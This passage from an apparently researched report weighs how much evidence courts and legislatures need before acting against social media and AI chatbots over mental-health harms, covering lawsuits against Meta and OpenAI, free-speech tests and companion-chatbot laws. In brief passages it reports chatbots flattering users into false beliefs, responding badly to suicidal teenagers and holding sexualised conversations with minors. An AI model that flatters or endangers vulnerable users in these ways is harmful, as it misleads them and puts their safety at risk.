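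This count measures teenagers' decisions rather than their health, so a girl who would have avoided Instagram if warned counts as a violation even if the app never upset her. The number is also hard to check. Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024, so 75,000 equals 42 percent of the teenage users in an average month, although more than 180,000 individuals passed through the age group over those years. Meta could test how many teenagers a warning deters by showing one to a random sample of new users and recording how many still sign up.

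Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the nuisance claim himself after a second trial in May. On 6 August he found that New Mexico has a youth mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms are "a significant contributing cause."

He relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who analysed a 2023 survey of the state's pupils and adjusted for the other risks it recorded. Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one problem, the share was 21 percent.

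A figure like this is far more useful to a state than to an individual plaintiff. If one of the affected children sued, the figure would imply a roughly one in five chance that social media caused her problem, well below the civil standard of proof. But a state with 200,000 children of that age could use the same estimate to argue that social media had harmed 20,000 of them, without identifying any individual child.

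The estimate still has the weaknesses of the survey behind it. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court reports that high-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 percent more likely than other students to have symptoms of depression, and 25 percent more likely to have attempted suicide. The judge introduced these figures by writing that increasing use "has led to increasing harms." A single survey cannot show whether the heavy use or the harm came first, even with Ward's adjustments for other risks. The finding also goes further than the National Academies' sceptical report of 2023.

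Ward's figures cover all social media, not just Meta's platforms. Judge Biedscheid cited a 2024 survey in which 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57 percent used TikTok, compared with 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook. He accepted that Meta shares responsibility with its rivals and held that it must remedy the nuisance only "to the extent of its contribution."

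Some of the harms he found can be proved without psychological research. School staff described pupils who could not stop checking Instagram in class. Investigators described adults using Meta's platforms to extort money from children by threatening to publish naked images of them. If an appeals court rejected the finding about mental illness, the state could still argue that these harms were a public nuisance.

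The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund for mental health screening, treatment and education. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares this to paying for an environmental clean-up, because the money is meant to reduce a continuing problem rather than compensate victims. The fund depends much more on the causal finding than the jury's penalty does, since there is little reason to make Meta pay for treatment if its platforms did not contribute to the illness.

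He also ordered warnings, restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The chatbot testimony in his findings concerned sexualised conversations, so the order is not a precedent for claims about delusions or dependence. He refused to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. Meta said it would appeal.

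### The $17 billion settlement

In mid-August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland. The trial was expected to last through October, but Meta settled on 26 August. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion.

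Meta agreed to pay $12 billion over ten years. It will pay the other $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar payments and restrictions, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Teenagers will generally be limited to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 am.

Other terms, which Bansal and Hendrix (2026) describe in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, require Meta to:

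- hide the number of likes from teenagers by default
- let teenagers switch to a feed that is not personalised
- remove some filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults within a year

The settlement does not deal with infinite scroll, one of the features that K.G.M. blamed for her addiction in the Los Angeles trial.

None of this settles a scientific question. The jury reached no verdict, and Meta denied the allegations. Meta also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the strength of the research. The states argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars (Fortune, *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement*, 2026). Even a 10 percent chance of losing $200 billion would be an expected loss of $20 billion. The states also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13, which they could prove without evidence about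 mental health.

The two-hour limit, which lawyers negotiated, is not a scientific finding either, so an expert should not cite it as evidence that a third hour is dangerous.

The agreement could produce useful evidence because an independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, outside researchers might never learn whether the limits changed how long teenagers spend online, let alone how they feel.

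### A school district's lost time

The settlement does not end the claims of school districts, which sue for their own costs. Breathitt County, a rural district in Kentucky, argued that the platforms' design made pupils use them compulsively and that staff had to deal with the disruption. It claimed $62,330 for items such as phone holders and monitoring software, $2,183 for property damaged in a TikTok challenge, and between $2.2 million and $3.0 million for lost staff time.

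A district can prove costs like these without a psychiatric diagnosis. If a teacher spends ten minutes of a lesson getting pupils off their phones, that time is lost whether or not the pupils are addicted. But the district still has to connect the disruption to something the companies did wrong, and the companies argued that its evidence was mostly about smartphones or "social media" in general.

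On 9 February 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the district's negligence and nuisance claims go to trial. In her *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment*, she held that under Kentucky law each company's conduct needed only to be a substantial factor in the harm, and that jurors could infer this from circumstantial evidence. She had already ruled that the district could not base its claims on endless feeds or on algorithms that promote addictive use. The district could still base them on weak age checks, poor parental controls, inadequate tools for limiting screen time, and obstacles to deleting an account.

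The inference is reasonable for age checks. In a 2021 survey, 19.2 percent of the district's sixth graders said they checked social media every couple of minutes, which they couldn't have done if age checks had kept them from opening accounts. The inference is weaker for parental controls, which were used on fewer than 0.4 percent of young people's Facebook and Instagram accounts. The district blamed Meta's design, but many parents might have ignored better controls too.

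The estimate of lost time is also uncertain. The district's expert asked teachers how many minutes social media had taken from a typical day at various points since 2014. Teachers are unlikely to remember this accurately, just as teenagers misjudge their own screen time. Some pupils would have played games or sent texts if they had no social media. The district's high school bought containers for storing phones during class in 2023–24, so an expert could have checked whether teaching time recovered, although this would have measured the effect of phones in general rather than the four companies' apps.

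The district also wanted the companies to pay for a 15-year plan to address the effects on its schools. The companies objected that the plan mainly provided mental health services, and so concerned injuries to pupils rather than to the district. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let the district ask a jury for the plan's cost as future damages, but did not let it ask her for the same money as a remedy for the nuisance. The claim for the plan depends far more on psychological evidence than the claim for phone holders does.

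She decided only that a jury could find for the district, and the case settled before a jury heard it. The four companies paid $27 million, about nine times the past costs the district claimed, so the payment is a poor measure of those costs. After the last company settled in May, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, listed the next trials as the Tennessee Attorney General's case, then scheduled for July, and the Tucson Unified School District's case, then scheduled for January 2027.

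### State suits against AI companies

Attorneys general are now using the same kinds of claim against AI companies. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI relies on consumer-protection and privacy law. The private firm representing the state helped lead the opioid and social media litigation, according to Bloomberg Government. Character.AI's bankruptcy probably won't stop the case. A state can usually continue a suit to enforce its laws against a bankrupt company, though it has to collect any money through the bankruptcy court.

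In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's Attorney General accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks. The complaint's ten counts differ greatly in how much they depend on mental harm.

| Florida's counts | Main allegation | Does the state have to prove mental harm? |
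|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices | OpenAI sold a dangerous product without proper testing or age checks | Not if it proves another substantial injury |
| 2. Unconscionable practices | Users, including children, had to accept one-sided terms | Mostly not |
| 3. Deceptive practices | OpenAI misled people about safety, reliability and testing | Not for reliability or testing. For undisclosed risks of addiction or cognitive decline, it has to show that the risk is real |
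| 4. Children's data | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without parental consent | No |
| 5–6. Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI failed to take care in designing and testing ChatGPT | Yes, unless it relies on violence or another physical injury |
| 7–8. Defective design and failure to warn | ChatGPT was unsafe, and OpenAI did not warn users | Yes, with the same exception |
| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation | Families relied on a false promise that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers | Yes, since the alleged results are self-harm, cognitive decline and addiction |
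| 10. Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers public health and safety | Not if it proves another public harm |

The fourth count is the clearest example of a claim that requires no psychological evidence. Florida would have to show what data OpenAI collected, from whom, and whether a parent had agreed.

Florida's lawyers also dispute how ChatGPT's reliability is advertised. They contrast advertisements showing ChatGPT helping to run a farm with an international study in which about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about the news had errors. The study pooled results from several chatbots, so it does not give ChatGPT's own error rate, but the state could measure that quickly. OpenAI could reply that some of its promotion, such as Sam Altman's line about a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket," is ordinary boasting that no reasonable consumer takes literally.

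How a court counts violations could matter more than any expert testimony about addiction. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If its courts counted each misled user as a violation, as New Mexico's did, 75,000 misled users would cost OpenAI as much as $750 million.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints have long identical passages, so the suits do not reflect eight independent investigations. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. Arizona's Attorney General put that charge in the title of her announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*.

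The October suits list harms that include delusions, suicide and weaker critical thinking, as well as bad medical and tax advice. The states also object to the collection of children's data and to AI agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tested its agents. A state could win on several of the non-psychological claims even if it lost every argument about psychology.

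More cases may follow. A coalition of attorneys general was investigating OpenAI in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), and the company said it was cooperating. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September.

### Do these suits avoid the causal question?

In its public reply to the October suits, OpenAI said that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections," that no system can be perfect, and that states should make policy for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company was answering the charge of deception and did not mention causation. The states can test that answer by checking whether the protections work.

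AI companies could also object, as the social media companies did in Breathitt County's case, that the evidence does not connect their conduct to the harm. They could fairly complain about how states present these cases, too. Florida's lawyers open with suicides, lost thinking skills and addicted children, but they could win on claims about children's data and misleading advertisements. The public might then take the verdict as proof that ChatGPT damages minds. In its headline on the New Mexico case, PBS News similarly reported that the jury had found Meta's platforms harmful to children, although the jurors were deciding whether Meta had broken a law on unfair trade practices.

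The objection is a weak defence to a deception claim. A carmaker that invents a safety rating has broken the law even if none of its cars crash, and a court can fine it and make it correct the advertisement. The objection is much stronger against remedies that assume people are ill. Florida is also seeking money to abate the alleged nuisance. If it wants to spend that money on treating addiction or cognitive decline, OpenAI can fairly insist that the state first prove ChatGPT contributed to those conditions.

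## How much evidence a legislature needs

An American legislature can pass a law about chatbots without proof of harm, but it may have to defend its evidence if a company persuades a court that the law burdens speech protected by the First Amendment. The court then applies one of two tests.

Strict scrutiny usually applies to a law that treats speech differently because of its subject or message. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest, such as protecting children's health, and that no less restrictive measure would do so. Intermediate scrutiny usually applies to a law that burdens speech without regard to the speech's subject or message. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) that such a law does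 not have to be the least restrictive option.

### Violent video games and "ambiguous proof"

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. It is still the leading case on how judges should treat psychological research in a free-speech dispute. Justice Antonin Scalia applied strict scrutiny in his majority opinion. He wrote that the state's studies "do not prove that violent video games cause minors to act aggressively," according to the Media Coalition, whose members brought the case. He thought the studies showed, at best, a correlation with tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing.

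Some of this research went beyond correlation by randomly assigning people to play a violent or a non-violent game, so psychologists could show that the game caused the difference in results. But the outcomes they measured were weak evidence of harm. In one study, children who had played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore," and Scalia saw no compelling interest in preventing that. The state's main expert had also conceded that Bugs Bunny cartoons had similar effects, which made it hard to explain why California restricted only games.

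California argued that legislators may act on a reasonable prediction when studies conflict. Scalia replied that the state bears the risk of uncertainty under strict scrutiny, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice." Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, found the studies good enough and thought judges should defer to legislators when experts disagree. Scalia's rule is much harder to meet than the civil standard of proof, so evidence that barely satisfied a jury would probably not save a law under *Brown*.

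A state that banned flattering chatbots today would be in much the same position as California in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down its ban on selling violent video games to minors. The best experiment such a state could cite, on flattery and personal quarrels, measured overconfidence rather than mental illness.

### From pornography to social media

*Paxton* concerned a Texas law that makes websites check users' ages if at least a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, and upheld it 6–3. In 2004 the Court had applied a stricter test to a federal law with a similar aim, as CRS's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) points out.

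States now cite *Paxton* in defence of social media laws, but it gives them limited help with evidence. The justices did not have to decide whether pornography damages teenagers, because in 1968 the Court had allowed states to ban its sale to minors without requiring scientific proof of harm. A state could probably use the same reasoning to ban chatbots from sexually explicit role-play with children. It could not use that reasoning to restrict conversations about physics or loneliness, which minors have a right to take part in.

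Florida's law bars children under 14 from social media platforms that have features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In November 2025, a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, voted 2–1 to let the state enforce the law for the time being. The ruling, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025), describes the platform features as ones "the legislature determined were addictive," so an expert should not cite it as a judicial finding that they are. On 14 October 2026, a different panel ruled unanimously for Florida. It held that the law applies regardless of what people discuss on a platform, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026).

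A day later the same court rejected a challenge to Georgia's law, which requires parental consent for users under 16. NetChoice, the trade association that brings most of these cases, had asked the court to strike down the whole law but had not shown the full range of websites it covers, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Georgia therefore won without the court deciding whether social media harms children.

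A judge examined the psychological evidence most directly in Ohio's case. The state requires parental consent for anyone under 16 to open an account on many social media sites. In the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny because the law's coverage depends partly on a site's subject matter, namely music and celebrities. He concluded that the law passed and distinguished *Brown* partly on the ground that Ohio had better evidence. He relied on the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory and on researchers who had found "a potentially significant connection" between social media and harms such as depression.

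Clay's reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Brown*. He acknowledged that much of the research shows only correlation, and a "potentially significant" connection sounds like the ambiguous proof that Scalia rejected. Clay held that Ohio had enough evidence because the link seemed "neither novel nor implausible," a standard he took from a case about election spending. The theory of ego depletion would have met that standard too. He also faulted NetChoice for not showing that other media do similar harm, although strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state. The two sides had agreed to skip discovery, so experts were not questioned at length as they were in the Los Angeles litigation.

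Clay also wrote only for himself on this point. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because she thought NetChoice, as in the Georgia case, had not shown what it needed to challenge the whole law. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He did not doubt that social media can harm minors, but he could not see how a parent's one-time consent would prevent lost sleep or depression afterwards. His objection is the strongest in the case because Ohio would need evidence that the consent rule itself helps, not just better evidence of harm, to answer it.

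Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt that the Surgeon General's advisory admits there is no causal evidence. This is overstated, because the advisory cites the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which was designed to test causation. His stronger point is that the advisory also describes benefits, especially for gay and transgender teenagers, which get little weight in Clay's opinion.

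The Supreme Court may have to settle the matter. NetChoice previewed a petition over the Ohio law in October (MediaPost, *NetChoice To SCOTUS*, 2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that a similar Mississippi law was probably unconstitutional, though he voted to let the state enforce it in the meantime. In July 2026 the Court also let Texas enforce a law requiring parental permission for most app downloads while lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). These temporary orders do not decide whether the laws are constitutional or whether the apps are harmful.

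### Does a chatbot law regulate speech, design or disclosure?

Florida's and Ohio's laws have similar aims, but the judges treated them differently because Florida's is based on features and Ohio's is based partly on content. Whether a chatbot law is based on features or content will largely determine how much evidence a state needs to defend it.

| What the law regulates | Example | Likely test | What the state would need to show |
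|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | A chatbot may not agree with a user's delusions | Strict scrutiny | Such replies cause serious harm, and nothing milder would work |
| Design | No memory of past conversations for users under 16 | Intermediate scrutiny, or less if the feature is not expression | The harm is real, and the rule would reduce it |
| Factual disclosure | "You are talking to an AI" | A lenient test for uncontroversial facts | Some users could be misled |
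| Health warning | "This product can cause psychosis" | Intermediate or strict scrutiny if the claim is disputed | The warning is true and not misleading |

States' best argument that a chatbot's behaviour is design comes from a ruling on social media feeds. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976, a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. He accepted that a company expresses a value judgment when it bans posts about self-harm, but he wrote that a feed that ranks posts by what a user will probably watch is "merely a mirror," according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). A state could argue that a chatbot's flattery is also a mirror. Nobody at OpenAI decided to tell a particular man that he had broken the laws of physics, and the company attributed its sycophantic update of April 2025 partly to training on users'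 thumbs-up ratings.

AI companies can answer that a feed arranges other people's posts, while a chatbot writes sentences that convey ideas, and that readers have a right to receive those ideas even if no human chose the words. Judge Conway left this argument open in *Garcia* when she let Character Technologies invoke its users' rights. Davila's distinction also partly helps the companies, because a developer that trains its model to discuss suicide in some circumstances and refuse in others is making the kind of value judgment he called expressive.

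Both arguments are good, but they apply to different laws. A law that turns off memory for children by default doesn't restrict which ideas a chatbot may express, so a court should probably treat it as a regulation of design. A ban on agreeing with false beliefs would require officials to decide which beliefs are false. The state would have a much better case for a narrow rule against encouraging a suicidal user to die, because the harm is grave and many states already forbid people from doing this.

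Factual disclosure is the easiest option for a legislature. Telling users that a chatbot is not human requires almost no psychological research. Health warnings are riskier. The Texas law in *Paxton* also required pornographic sites to post an official warning with the disputed claim that pornography is "proven to harm human brain development." A federal appeals court struck down the warnings as compelled speech, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the decision.

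California chose its words more carefully for social media. Its warning states that, according to the Surgeon General, social media is "associated with" significant mental health harms and "has not been proven safe" for young users. Each phrase is defensible, but many parents will read "associated with" as "causes," and nobody could prove that a product used by most teenagers is safe for all of them. Opponents sued over the California law in October (Bilyk 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*). In November, NetChoice sued over a similar New York law, which it says makes websites act as the state's mouthpieces (Foster 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The rulings should help clarify how a state could word a warning about chatbots.

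No appeals court appears to have decided whether a law on companion chatbots violates the First Amendment. The nearest AI case concerns Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images of people. In September 2026, a federal judge denied a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block the ban, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticizes the judge for counting xAI's delay in suing against the company. The case offers little guidance on psychological evidence, because the victim of a fake nude image is usually someone other than the user and the injury is easy to identify.

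### What lawmakers relied on

Legislators in several countries acted before anyone had shown that chatbots or social media cause mental illness. They relied on different kinds of evidence, and their laws leave regulators with different things to prove later.

| Law | Start date | Main requirement | Must a regulator prove psychological harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Plans for handling suicidal users, and break reminders for minors | No |
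| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Similar plans, and reminders to all users that the companion is not human | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Yes, or that it is reasonably likely |
| Australia's minimum age law | 10 December 2025 | Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts | No |

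Supporters of California's SB 243 pointed to individual tragedies, above all the death of Sewell Setzer, whose mother campaigned for the bill. A single case can show that a chatbot may respond badly to a suicidal child, which is enough to justify a plan for such conversations, even though it cannot show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. New York's legislature passed its law as part of the state budget, a process not designed for weighing research.

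The evidence for reminders is weaker. California requires them at least every three hours for users the company knows to be minors. OpenAI's figures suggest that few teenagers talk to ChatGPT for that long at a stretch, so if companion apps are similar, few children will see the reminders. Those few may be the ones most at risk, but nobody has shown that a reminder helps them. From July 2027, companies must also report how often they refer users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users are suicidal, because detection has improved or because the company has more customers.

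The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm." The ban applies only if the technique also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission proposed the first version of the Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, so lawmakers were initially responding to a general fear of manipulation rather than to research on chatbots.

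Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, significant harm can be psychological. Regulators should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Small harms can also add up over time. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the final interpretation.

This test is easier to meet than a jury's because a regulator can act on likely harm before anyone has become ill, but harder because the regulator must connect a technique to a distorted decision and the decision to the harm. If a companion app pleads with users not to log off, an experiment could show that the pleas keep people talking for longer than they intended. The regulator would still need evidence that the extra hours are likely to seriously harm them, for example by disrupting their sleep or schooling.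 In Allan Brooks's case, ChatGPT's flattery may have distorted his decisions, but a regulator would also have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive, or that it exploited one of the listed vulnerabilities.

Australia's Parliament passed its social media minimum age law in November 2024, relying mainly on parents' concerns and research linking social media to poor mental health. No country had tested a national age limit for social media, and more than 140 academics and other experts had signed an open letter calling it too blunt. Australia's constitutional protection for political communication is narrower than the First Amendment, so legislators had less reason to fear that a court would demand better studies. The law's early results are too uncertain to show whether its supporters or critics were right.

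China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human operator to take over when a user threatens suicide, and a ban on designing services to replace social contact or create dependence. It treated dependence as a risk to prevent, without first requiring proof that it makes people ill. American lawmakers could adopt the two-hour reminder fairly easily. A broad ban on encouraging dependence would be harder to defend in court, because the judge would ask what dependence means and what evidence shows it is harmful.

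Federal legislators have considered stricter rules than California's. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. The month before, parents of teenagers who had died, including Sewell's mother and Adam Raine's father, had testified to a Senate subcommittee. Their testimony is good evidence that some chatbots failed suicidal teenagers, but a ban would also affect millions of minors who are not in crisis. The trials of companion chatbots mostly enrolled adults, so they cannot show whether a ban would make those minors better off.

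### Acting before the evidence is in

Supporters of early action often appeal to the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle comes from environmental policy, but it suits the argument about chatbots well. Suicide is irreversible, and a model might be retired before a trial large enough to settle whether it causes psychosis could finish. Companies also hold much of the data, so requiring lawmakers to wait for proof can reward companies for not looking for it. Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, made a similar case in 2024 when he called for warning labels on social media, arguing that a doctor in an emergency cannot wait for perfect information.

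The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known reply to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because restrictions create risks too. A ban on companion chatbots might prevent one suicide and contribute to another, and both would be irreversible. Warnings about antidepressants may have caused harm this way. After American regulators warned in 2003 and 2004 that the drugs could increase suicidal thinking in young people, prescriptions fell. Some researchers concluded that more young people then harmed themselves because they went untreated, though others dispute how those researchers measured self-harm.

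Opponents of restrictions also object that the people who lose access to a product often have the fewest alternatives. Masnick gives the example of a gay teenager whose parents disapprove of him and who finds support online. A chatbot might similarly support someone who cannot afford a therapist or who is awake at three in the morning. Age limits also burden adults, who have to prove their age, a point Judge Robin Rosenbaum made in her dissent from the 2025 Florida ruling (WUSF, 2025). In *Sweet Sixteen and Never Been Online*, Takala (2025) finds it ironic that Australia will jail ten-year-olds but not trust them with Instagram.

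In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might unintentionally ban the products for minors altogether. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can show that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply. The bill's supporters could argue that makers of toys and medicines have to demonstrate safety before they sell to children. But drug makers only have to prove that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, and AB 1064 made no allowance for benefits.

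The precautionary case is therefore much stronger for a crisis referral than for a ban. A referral burdens most users little, while a ban takes away whatever good the product does. Legislators must still decide how likely and how severe a harm must be to justify each measure, and they can easily misjudge this because harms are more visible to them than benefits. A mother whose son died after talking to a chatbot can testify at a hearing, but a boy who is alive because of one may not know it, so legislators won't hear about his case.

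## Matching the strength of evidence to the measure

Evidence about a chatbot can justify a warning label but be far too weak to justify a ban, because a mistaken ban does much more damage than a mistaken label. A legislator can estimate how much evidence a measure needs by comparing the burden it would impose with the harm it would prevent.

### A different threshold for each measure

Suppose a measure costs *C* whether or not a claim of harm is true, and prevents harm worth *B* if the claim is true. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, the expected benefit is *p* × *B*. The measure is worth adopting when that exceeds *C*, which means:

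> *p* > *C* ÷ *B*

A warning might cause 1 unit of harm, mostly needless worry, and prevent 20 units if the claim is true. Its threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. A ban on companion chatbots might cause 60 units of harm, mostly lost help and enjoyment, and prevent 100 if the claim is true. Its threshold is 60 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about the evidence can be right to support one measure and oppose the other. If the claim has a 30 percent chance of being true, the warning prevents an expected 6 units of harm and causes 1, while the ban prevents an expected 30 and causes 60.

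A ban that passes its own threshold may still be the wrong choice. At a probability of 65 percent, the ban has an expected net benefit of 5, but the warning has one of 12. The ban is better than the warning only above about 74 percent.

Doctors use similar reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formula for the threshold, 1 ÷ (1 + net benefit ÷ net harm). The ban in the example has a net benefit of 40 if the claim is true and a net harm of 60 if it is false, so the formula again gives 60 percent. When the two amounts are equal, it gives 50 percent, which is the civil standard of proof. That standard makes sense if wrongly making a company pay is about as bad as wrongly leaving an injured person without compensation.

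Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice. Psychosis is rare, so a ban would prevent few cases, and *B* should already reflect that. The probability *p* should be the chance that chatbots cause such cases at all, so a legislator who also lowers *p* because few users become psychotic has discounted the harm twice.

Their model also lets people weigh the harm of a treatment more or less heavily than the harm of the disease. A legislator who gives double weight to what users lose would double both thresholds. The warning would then need a probability of 10 percent and the ban 120 percent, so no evidence could justify the ban.

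### What the formula leaves out

A favorable cost-benefit analysis may not be enough to justify a measure that restricts rights. For example, a court applying strict scrutiny will not uphold a restriction on speech just because its expected benefits exceed its costs.

The formula also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gains and who loses. A ban imposes a loss on every teenager who uses a companion chatbot in order to protect a minority of them. Legislators can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a duty to test the product, because the cost falls mainly on the company that profits from the product.

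Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A state can withdraw a mistaken warning within months, but a suicide is permanent. A state can in principle reverse a ban, but the ban removes the users researchers would need to study to learn whether it was a mistake.

Finally, a legislature can wait for better data. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, showed that doctors need two thresholds for the probability of disease when a test is available. They should do nothing below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

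Suppose the ban's costs and benefits build up evenly over ten years, and a study costing 2 units would settle the claim after one year. A legislature could wait for the result and ban the product only if the claim proves true. It would then keep nine tenths of the net benefit of 40, or 36, so its expected gain from waiting is 36*p* − 2. Waiting is the best choice at any probability between about 6 and 91 percent. For the warning, waiting is never best, because the study costs more than the warning. Real studies are seldom so decisive, which narrows the range, and waiting is pointless if nobody is running the study.

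### Should scientists decide how much evidence is enough?

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk." In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that this risk makes ethics part of science. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

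Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let others decide whether to accept them. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis who will receive the vaccine. Schools, juries and legislatures likewise use research on chatbots for different purposes, so a scientist who announces that chatbots "cause psychosis," or that there is "no evidence" they do, has in effect chosen one threshold for all of them.

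Rudner had anticipated the objection and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This is true but does little to weaken the objection, since the scientist can report a range and let a legislator check whether the whole range lies above the threshold.

Douglas (2000) offers a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She argues that scientists make risky choices long before they report a result. Her example is experiments that test whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Researchers can reduce both errors only by improving the experiment, for example by using more animals.

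The Vanderbilt researchers who searched hospital records for AI psychosis faced a similar choice whenever a patient's notes were ambiguous. Counting the case risked blaming a chatbot for an unrelated illness, while excluding it risked missing real harm. A legislator cannot tell from their total of 28 patients how they handled these cases.

Jeffrey's advice is still the best starting point for an expert witness or adviser, because voters and courts have not authorised scientists to decide how much of a burden a ban may impose. To address Douglas's point, the expert should also show how the estimate changes under other defensible analytical choices, as Orben and Przybylski did for screen time.

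### Rival standards of evidence

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski have since been associated with quite different proposals. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that research is too slow for products that change every week. According to the University of Cambridge, they describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and independent scientists lack the money and data to do it themselves. Good evidence then arrives too late for governments to act, which gives companies even less reason to pay for it.

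Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence" for starting to test a remedy. Panels of experts, affected people or other members of the public would set the standard, and it would be lower for a company that obstructed research and hid its own safety tests. They also want public registries of harm. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes one such registry, a list of possible harms that researchers have not yet confirmed. Designs would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in.

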